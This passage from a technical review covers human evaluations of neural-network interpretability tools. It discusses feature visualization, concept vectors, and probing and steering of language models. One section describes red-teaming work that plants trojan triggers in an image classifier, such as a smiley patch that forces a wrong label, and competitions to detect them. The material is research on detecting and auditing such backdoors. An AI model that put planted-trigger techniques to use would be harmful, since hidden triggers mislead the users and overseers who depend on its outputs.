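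Participants often disagreed. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Average kappa was at most 0.40, and people who saw synthetic images were among the less consistent. Two analysts looking at the same visualization may reach different conclusions about what matters for the channel.

### Larger and newer networks

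Networks newer than Inception-V1 have more units and learn from far more images, which might allow each unit to specialize in one recognizable thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for this effect in nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as Inception-V1, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers to the two-photograph task, covering 767 units.

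With natural exemplars, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Exemplars were more helpful than synthetic images for every network tested with both. This included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

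Testing every unit of a network in this way is expensive. For the roughly 7,000 units of Inception-V1, the team estimated a cost of about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses a model of how similar people find two images and computes, for each of the two new photographs q,

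D(q) = (mean similarity to the strongly activating images) − (mean similarity to the weakly activating images).

If one photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, its D is 0.3. If the other has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, its D is −0.1, and the program assigns a higher probability to the first. A unit's score is the average probability that the program assigns to the right answer.

These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human answers. The team then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and tested these on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the program's scores tended to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately.

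The program only compares pictures, without identifying what a unit detects, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as possible. This shows that people could do well on the task without understanding the unit, though it doesn't prove that they solve it the same way the program does. A high score is good evidence that the images at each end of the unit's range look alike, but weaker evidence that anyone knows which property of those images causes the activation.

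### Less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from the far ends of the range to measure the best performance people could achieve. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but used less extreme photographs for the question, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

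Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy with natural exemplars and lowered accuracy with synthetic images almost to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

The harder task would be unfair if the most extreme photographs formed a separate group that activated the unit for a different reason. The team found no such group, as activations tapered off smoothly towards the top. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect from Geirhos and colleagues' theorems. It means the figures of 82 and 92 per cent in the original experiment don't indicate how well people can predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

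Participants can also answer correctly by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show maize, the photograph with maize is probably the wrong one, whatever the unit responds to. Several of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they did this. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the strategy's effect by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer (46 participants).

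In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and this transformer 80. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves gains of about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the transformer is the more interpretable of the two. That conclusion depends on the method of correction, because ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer 26.4 of a possible 46.4, or about 57 per cent in both cases. The control experiment shows that small differences between networks on this task are not meaningful, but it doesn't establish a new ranking.

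### Directions instead of neurons

All the units in these experiments were single neurons or channels, many of which may respond to several things. *Sparks of Explainability*, which evaluated MACO with the covered-photograph task, suggests repeating such studies with meaningful directions in activation space, such as those CRAFT finds.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with CRAFT directions, using 16,835 answers from 481 participants. They started with 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, decomposed its layer's activations for these photographs into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the two-photograph task with exemplars of either the neuron or the direction.

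People did better with the directions than with neurons in all three of the team's experiments, and the advantage was larger in later layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but this showed only with directions, apparently because ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, had a similar advantage over neurons in AlexNet, an older network.

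These results are encouraging for methods that look for directions, but Colin and colleagues define interpretability as visual coherence, meaning that people can spot a common pattern in the exemplars and recognize it in new images. A method that groups similar activations together is likely to do well by this standard, whether or not the pattern people see is the one the network responds to.

Sparse autoencoders are a more common tool than CRAFT for separating mixed meanings. Colin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO image of each feature, nine exemplars, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in the exemplars. They then did one of two tasks, neither of which let them answer by eliminating a wrong picture. Some clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature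 in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

A click scores 50 if the feature's activation at that place equals the average for the photograph, and 100 if it is the highest. Between these, the score depends on rank. For instance, if activation is below average in 70 per cent of the photograph, a click on a place with higher activation than 85 per cent of the photograph scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. The table shows results from 377 participants. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

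| Network | Training data | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

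People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating these features and agreed least about what the features were. Researchers have treated DINOv2's features as interpretable, and an analyst who relied on confidence would have agreed. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reference images that made people more confident also made them more accurate. Since confidence does not always track accuracy, it cannot reliably replace a test.

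Colin and colleagues conclude that the four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks, are less interpretable than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. Part of this gap depends on how they scored the clicks. They used a heatmap from an attribution method as the correct answer. When they rescored the same clicks with a different attribution method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4, and the smaller network trained on labels fell behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The choice of features may also favour networks trained on labels, because the team selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs.

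Features that were active in a small, well-defined area were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. Six networks are too few to show that this property causes higher scores. The study also had no group that saw neurons, so it can't show how much sparse autoencoders help.

### Concepts and the whole model

Someone who could predict every unit perfectly would still need to know how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore distinguishes explanation utility from debugging utility, which is the increase in the chance that a person repairs an error. Studies of concept-based explanations come closer to this aim because they usually ask participants about the model's output or what it relies on.

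Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that explanations change with the probe dataset, also studied how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 participants weighted lists of concepts as explanations for scene classes. Participants marked which concepts appeared in a photograph and predicted the model's output. They recognized about 72 per cent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but only about 57 per cent when it had 32. Most preferred the shorter lists, and the team recommends using no more than 32 concepts, though many methods use hundreds.

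The limit applies to people who have to check each concept themselves. Software that marks the concepts in the photograph would make longer lists easier to use, but the user would then depend on the software's concept detectors, which have all the problems described in the previous section. Shortening the list may leave out concepts that affect the decision.

A more demanding test is whether people can discover what a model relies on. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal and linked some attributes to the classes, so they could measure which attributes the trained network used. They asked 240 participants to identify these attributes with one of three aids: a concept-based explanation, images altered to change the network's output, or a plain display of images with the network's predictions.

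The plain display worked better than the concept-based explanation. The altered images did about as well as the plain display overall and helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The study covers one artificial dataset and one concept-based method, which had to discover its own concepts instead of testing ones that a user had named. Even so, it shows why other studies should compare explanations with examples as well as with no explanation, since an explanation that is better than none may still be worse than looking at some examples. Synthetic images were likewise less useful than exemplars in the two-photograph task.

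Professionals can bring knowledge that crowdworkers lack, and a wrong decision may have worse consequences for them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions without help, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for and marked them in the picture. The AI's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. Adding the explanation made them more confident and increased their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

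This trial shows that experts can find a concept-based explanation convincing without making better decisions because of it. Extra trust helps or harms depending on whether the system is right, so average confidence can't show if an explanation helps people notice a mistake. The trial isn't a test of CAVs, because the system learned its concepts from dermatologists' annotations.

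## Attempts to find planted and hidden faults

Many people use explanations to look for faults in a model. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults, so several teams have planted a fault in a model and checked whether an explanation exposes it. Concept tests can expose some planted faults when the user already suspects them, but they do much worse otherwise.

### A hospital tag in the X-rays

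Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images. To recreate this situation, the team added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognized ten dog breeds.

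The team then confirmed that the networks used the signal by adding it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did for every signal and class.

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect. When the team also tested the planted signal as a concept, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. The team found no significant difference between faulty and clean networks for any of the three signals when they compared only the scores for the ordinary concepts. The scores may still have differed, but an engineer without a clean network for comparison would have had even less evidence of a fault.

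Adebayo and colleagues also report that TCAV did not falsely indicate that clean networks used the signals. Their statistics support this less clearly than their text suggests. They count it as a false alarm when a clean network's explanations resemble a faulty network's, and their test found no significant difference between the two, which is a bad result by that definition. Goyal and colleagues' experiments did produce a clear false alarm, for a colour that had no effect on the network.

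Heatmaps gave false alarms. On the dog photographs, they matched the outline of the tag about as well for clean networks (0.73 to 0.81 on a scale up to 1) as for faulty ones (0.71 to 0.88). The team also tested a method that ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. It could identify the signal, but only if the user first chose a test image that contained it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

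| Explanation | No warning, clean model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, clean model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that only people with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, but the median ratings suggest that the warning mattered less than this implies. Among people with TCAV scores, the median rating for the faulty model was one point below that for the clean one with or without a warning, and the warning lowered both medians by a point. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both models rather than better at spotting the fault, although medians on a five-point scale can hide small differences.

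*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on that task.

### Why an untested concept leaves no trace

TCAV measures sensitivity along one CAV at a time. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond to the wrist, the ulna and the hospital tag. The gradient of a class score might be (0.5, 0.1, 3) in a faulty network and (0.5, 0.1, 0) in a clean one. The CAVs for the wrist and the ulna are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so they give sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.1 in both networks. An analyst would need a CAV with a nonzero third component to see the difference, but would have no reason to compute one unless they already suspected the tag.

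Concept sensitivities also don't add up to a known total, so the analyst can't use a shortfall to tell that something is missing. The analyst could instead calculate what share of the gradient's squared length lies in the tested directions, which would be 100 per cent in the clean network and about 3 per cent in the faulty one. But in a real layer with 100,000 values and a dozen tested concepts, most of the gradient would probably lie outside the tested directions even in a sound network, so a low share would not be alarming.

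If a tested concept's CAV has picked up an unsuspected signal, as a CAV for horses can pick up pasture, that signal affects the scores, but its effect is attributed to the tested concept.

### Comparing visualizations with those of clean networks

Feature visualization doesn't require the user to name a concept, so it might reveal a fault that nobody suspects. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with caricatures, feature visualizations that start from a photograph. If f(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the photograph x, the caricature is the image x′ that maximizes f(x′) · f(x), with the usual regularization to limit noise. The caricature exaggerates whatever the layer detects in the photograph.

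They made caricatures of 50 photographs with ordinary and faulty versions of ResNet-50, and used a measure of visual difference to calculate

anomaly score = (mean distance from the suspect network's caricature to those of the clean networks) / (mean distance between the clean networks' caricatures).

A fault counted as detected if the suspect network's average score was higher than that of every one of the 12 clean networks, which differed only in their random starting points. The table compares caricatures with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, on faults that mostly have little effect on ordinary accuracy.

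| Fault | Networks | Detected with caricatures | Detected with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted pixel pattern causes errors | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Some training images had their class number written in a corner | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class was missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces in the training data were blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods detected every network with a more drastic change, such as training on very noisy images. But detection only means that the images differed, and a person might still be unable to tell what was wrong. For the networks trained with class numbers, the anomaly scores of caricatures were mostly no better than chance at identifying the photographs that contained a number.

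Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. In half of the networks with a planted pixel pattern, 30 to 50 per cent of the training data contained the pattern. Real models also differ from each other in many ways besides their random starting points, which would make a fault harder to distinguish from normal variation.

### Twelve planted triggers

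Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked whether people can identify a fault from synthetic images. The faults were trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the input. The team planted 12 of them in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style trigger and 1 in 1,500 for each natural object trigger.

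| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted into any picture makes it a "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Style | Any picture redrawn in the style of a jaguar's coat becomes a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82 to 100% |
| Natural object | Any picture that contains a fork becomes a "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

The researchers then used nine tools to create ten images for each trojan. Four of the tools were versions of feature visualization, which maximized either the target class's score or neurons in the layer before it. Most of the others searched for a patch that would make the network assign an ordinary photograph to the target class. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

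The best tool helped people find the right trigger 49 per cent of the time. The most successful tools included two that used an image generator to design patches and one, SNAFUE, that searched for natural image patches with a similar effect. Maximizing the class score also did comparatively well when a small network generated the image. There was no convincing evidence that it worked with Olah and colleagues' Fourier coordinates, the standard recipe for feature visualization. Visualizing neurons in the layer before the class scores worked less well than visualizing the class score itself. None of the tools reliably exposed the style triggers.

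Patches and visualizations are optimized for different objectives, which may explain part of the gap between them. An image that maximizes the score for "cicada" can show a cicada. A patch that makes the network classify a photograph of a street as "cicada" could also show one, but it has to work within an ordinary picture, where a fork is enough to produce that classification.

Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. They did best, but their lead over the best single tool wasn't statistically significant. They also had nine times as many images, so the result doesn't show that using different tools helped. Casper and colleagues still recommend combining tools, because each failed on different triggers in ways that were hard to predict. They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most of the methods struggled to beat a simple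 edge detector at locating it.

### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four secret trojans, which became part of a public competition described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The two challenges were to beat the 49 per cent record on the 12 known triggers and to guess the four secret ones by any means. The secret triggers were natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

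Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record on the first challenge by retraining an image generator to design patches. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, they and Angus Nicolson, the first author of the study that introduced Elements, also guessed all four secret triggers. Two other entries found three each. SNAFUE, one of the best tools in 2023, found only one, the spoon.

*TextCAVs* (2024) describes Nicolson's entry, a concept test that needs no example images. CLIP represents texts and images in the same space, so a linear layer can learn to translate CLIP's representations into the activations of the network under study. Translating the word "spoon" then gives a CAV for spoons, and the analyst calculates the concept sensitivity as usual. Because each new concept requires only a word, the analyst can test hundreds of concepts. For the competition, a language model listed words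 related to each ImageNet class, and the program ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each one than an ordinary network.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the two rounds that people can now find every patch and natural-object trigger with at least one tool. Style triggers remain difficult, perhaps because people struggle to recognize a style even from an accurate synthetic image.

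### Planted and natural faults

Planted triggers are easier to find than natural faults. A network tends to learn them as unusually strong associations, and the researchers chose objects that anyone would recognize. The participants also knew that a trigger existed and had eight options to choose from, whereas an auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers also used a clean network for comparison. This works because the trojans were added to an otherwise ordinary network. A natural fault usually comes from the training data, so other networks trained on the same data are likely to share it. For example, the network that drew dumbbells with arms attached would look normal beside another trained on the same photographs.

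Other differences make planted triggers harder to find. An expert might guess that a wolf detector relies on snow, but knowing about insects wouldn't help anyone guess that a cicada detector responds to forks. A rare trigger may also be missing from the images an analyst has, in which case natural exemplars can't reveal it. A natural shortcut that helped during training is usually common in the training data and may appear in many exemplars. It can still be hard to recognize as a fault, because snow around a wolf looks normal, unlike a fork beside a cicada.

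Planted faults also oversimplify scoring, because a tool gets no credit for revealing a real association that the experimenter didn't plant. One contestant guessed that the trigger for "punching bag" was boxing gloves. This was wrong because the planted trigger was a potted plant, but the network may well have learned to associate gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs.

### Searching for concepts automatically

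TextCAVs shows that testing a long list of candidate concepts can replace guessing the right one, but the method can only find concepts on the list. Words related to ImageNet's classes are mostly names of things, so they are likely to include "spoon" but not a blurred background. The method also depends on how well CLIP represents each word.

Methods that extract concepts from images don't need a predefined list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which builds its concepts from clusters of image segments. ACE can discover the hospital tag only if the tag ends up in a segment of its own, which happened in 25 per cent of their examples. Segmentation failed to isolate the stripes or the blur. The 25 per cent rate is less serious than it sounds, because ACE needs only enough clean segments to form a cluster, but a blur that covers the whole background has no separate segment to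 find.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested another approach, SpRAy, which makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. Each group may correspond to a different way of reaching the model's decision. On nine small datasets with a known shortcut, the method produced usable groups for five. SpRAy was consistently accurate only for the simplest shortcut, the brightness of the background in drawings of squares.

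Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand. They knew what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same result. In some cases, SpRAy instead grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in one class, and portraits by background colour when the intended shortcut was gender. The researchers counted these results as failures, but they may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned.

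With automatic discovery, the analyst no longer has to think of the concept, but the fault must still appear in the available images or vocabulary, the method must be able to separate it from everything else, and someone must recognize it as a fault. Sparse autoencoders and CRAFT return directions without names, so the analyst must recognize which of them, if any, represent faults.

### Correcting a known shortcut with a CAV

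Once an analyst has found a shortcut, a CAV can help to reduce the network's reliance on it. Delzer and Bender compared two ways of doing this. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations. If v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the mean activation of images without the shortcut, it replaces the activations a with

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v.

Every image then has the same component along v, so the later layers can't use that component to tell images apart. RR-ClArC instead penalizes the model's sensitivity to the concept during retraining, as Pahde and colleagues did.

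The conditions were deliberately hard. Most datasets had only 800 training images, and the smallest groups, such as blond men, had only 8. In all the versions shown below except the follicles, the shortcut agreed with the class for 98 per cent of images. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut when the researchers knew which images contained the shortcut.

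| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
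| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

P-ClArC improved the result on all nine datasets and RR-ClArC on eight, though neither helped much when the shortcut was gender. CAVs computed from the difference of means usually worked better than those from a support vector machine, which agrees with Pahde and colleagues' findings. The researchers computed each CAV from images of a single class so that the vector for the watermark would not also contain the smile.

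CFKD, which had the best result on six datasets, generates altered images that change the network's answer, has a teacher check whether the true class has changed, and retrains the network on the images where it hasn't. It doesn't use CAVs. The comparison favours CFKD somewhat, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the CAV-based methods did not have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Each dataset had only one original network, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

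RR-ClArC was less reliable when the shortcut labels came from SpRAy. Its accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8 per cent, below the uncorrected network's, while P-ClArC reached 78.3 per cent.

The settings were also hard to choose reliably. Both CAV-based methods depend heavily on the layer where they are applied, and the researchers chose that layer by accuracy on a validation set. For most datasets, this set contained only two images from each of the smallest groups. In one version of the hair-colour task, this led them to apply P-ClArC in the first layer, although the sixth gave the best accuracy on the much larger test set.

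## Tests of concept vectors in language models

Concept vectors work in much the same way for text as for images. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a list of activations for every token. To get a vector for honesty, an analyst can run the same questions through the model with honest and with dishonest answers and record the activations in one layer. Subtracting the mean for the dishonest answers from the mean for the honest ones gives a vector v, which is a CAV computed from texts instead of photographs. Researchers use such vectors in two main ways:

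- A linear probe detects the concept. For the activations h of a new text, it computes h·v and reports the concept as present if the result is high enough. Many probes use a trained classifier's direction instead of the difference of means.
- Steering changes the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, a program replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

For a very small α, steering changes an output by α times the concept sensitivity, which is used to compute the TCAV score. In practice, researchers use much larger values of α, for which the change in output can differ from this gradient-based estimate.

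An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about a concept, and successful steering shows that adding the concept's vector changes what the model writes. Neither shows that the concept caused an answer the model gave without steering.

### Passages that activate a unit

In language models, the counterpart of natural exemplars is a list of the passages that activate a unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that such a list can suggest a clear meaning that disappears when the passages come from a different collection of text. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at neurons in its last layer.

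The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described events, and the sentences from online novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, two people looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were strongly activating or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that strongly activated a neuron and in 14 per cent of the sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that strongly activated a random direction in activation space, which there is no reason to expect the model to use. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

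Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other, so they usually have something in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 per cent of pairs of neuron and word in the novels, but for only 7.4 per cent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. If the two collections were unrelated, the overlap would be about 6 per cent. The direction of the change matched in 5.9 per cent of pairs, against about 3 per cent expected by chance, so some neurons probably have a meaning that holds across collections. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation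 on several datasets. The image neuron that looked like a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with another supports the same advice.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AxBench*, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote texts containing each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognize words.

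The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and tested it on the other half.

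| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (trained classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
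| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Using the training examples to choose a sparse autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but not steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked far better than adding any vector.

The high detection scores are less impressive because counting words did almost as well. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a classifier could partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test examples with misleading words, which limits the benefit of this shortcut. A sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its label can't use the shortcut, so the comparison somewhat favours the trained methods.

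The steering comparison may have the opposite bias. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports very different steering scores for text, code and mathematics. It suggests that methods that need training did worse when their training instructions, such as mathematics problems, differed from the general instructions in the test. Prompting needs no training, so it avoids this problem.

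### Replies to AxBench

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' poor results are partly due to poor labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to something else, steering with it will fail however good the autoencoder is. Two later studies suggest that the choice of feature matters a great deal.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, kept only features with a high output score, which measures how well a feature can influence what the model writes. This nearly tripled the steering scores. Sparse autoencoders then did better than every other method that changes activations in one of the two layers tested, and reached 91 per cent of the best method's score in the other.

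Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They ran the posts through the larger Gemma model and matched its features with the tags. A feature matched "baseball" if it was active often enough in posts with that tag and rarely in others. For several forums, steering with the best-matched features scored nearly as high as LoRA, but still below prompting.

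The result shows that some features work well for steering a model toward the concepts they are named after, but it doesn't show that a user can find such a feature for any given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best-matched pairs, and used only tags with at least 50 posts. Prompting scored higher with their tags than with the original labels, so their concepts were probably easier. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept.

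Choosing features only by how well they detected a tag gave most of the improvement, without measuring their influence on the output. These features could usually steer the model towards the tag. One possible reason is that a sparse autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature, one to detect it and another to add it back when reconstructing the activations. Steering with a feature uses the second vector, while a probe has to use the same vector for detection and steering.

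Small trained additions to a model can also steer well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift adapter for each of AxBench's 500 concepts and found that the adapters steered about as well as LoRA. The researchers chose the rate for each concept using only the other 499, so that no concept influenced its own settings.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

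Training a probe can produce any direction that separates its examples, including one that the rest of the model barely uses. Suppose the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and later layers respond only to the first component. Steering with α = 10 then adds 6 units to the first component, which affect the output, and 8 to the second, which don't.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this explanation by restricting the probes to the directions in each layer that had the largest effect on later layers. The restricted probes steered much better, often about as well as the difference of means, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The ordinary probes had therefore gained a little accuracy from directions that were nearly useless for steering.

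In other experiments, probes could read concepts that steering could hardly change. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes predicted how errors in a model's written reasoning would affect its behaviour. Adding the probe's direction did not switch one type of behaviour to another at any strength. For the type hardest to change, none of 726 attempts produced a switch, and random directions had the same result.

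If steering with a concept vector has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could read how expert the model took its audience to be but steering had no effect, and concluded that the model encodes this state without acting on it. But the model could instead be using the information along a different direction, or in a way that adding one vector doesn't reproduce.

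Weak steering results can also stem from the measurement. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) obtained at most partial control over empathy in a model's answers, even when it added or removed the concept vector in every layer. But the automatic classifier that scored empathy could not detect differences as small as those steering might have caused.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

Steering that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) calls such inputs anti-steerable and reports that they made up almost half of many datasets. Some of the variation between inputs came from irrelevant details, such as the position of the desired answer, which could make the model easier or harder to steer towards it.

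Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes using 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and attitudes. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each dataset from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others with Llama 2, a model from Meta. The effect of steering on a question is the change in

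m = logit(desired answer) − logit(other answer).

Steering moved m the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. The share of answers that changed for the worse may be smaller, because a question counts as anti-steerable even if m only falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the model still prefers the desired answer. If the effects within a dataset follow a normal distribution, 3 per cent means that the average effect is 1.9 times the standard deviation, and 50 per cent means that it is zero. The vector would then have no consistent effect in either direction on the worst dataset.

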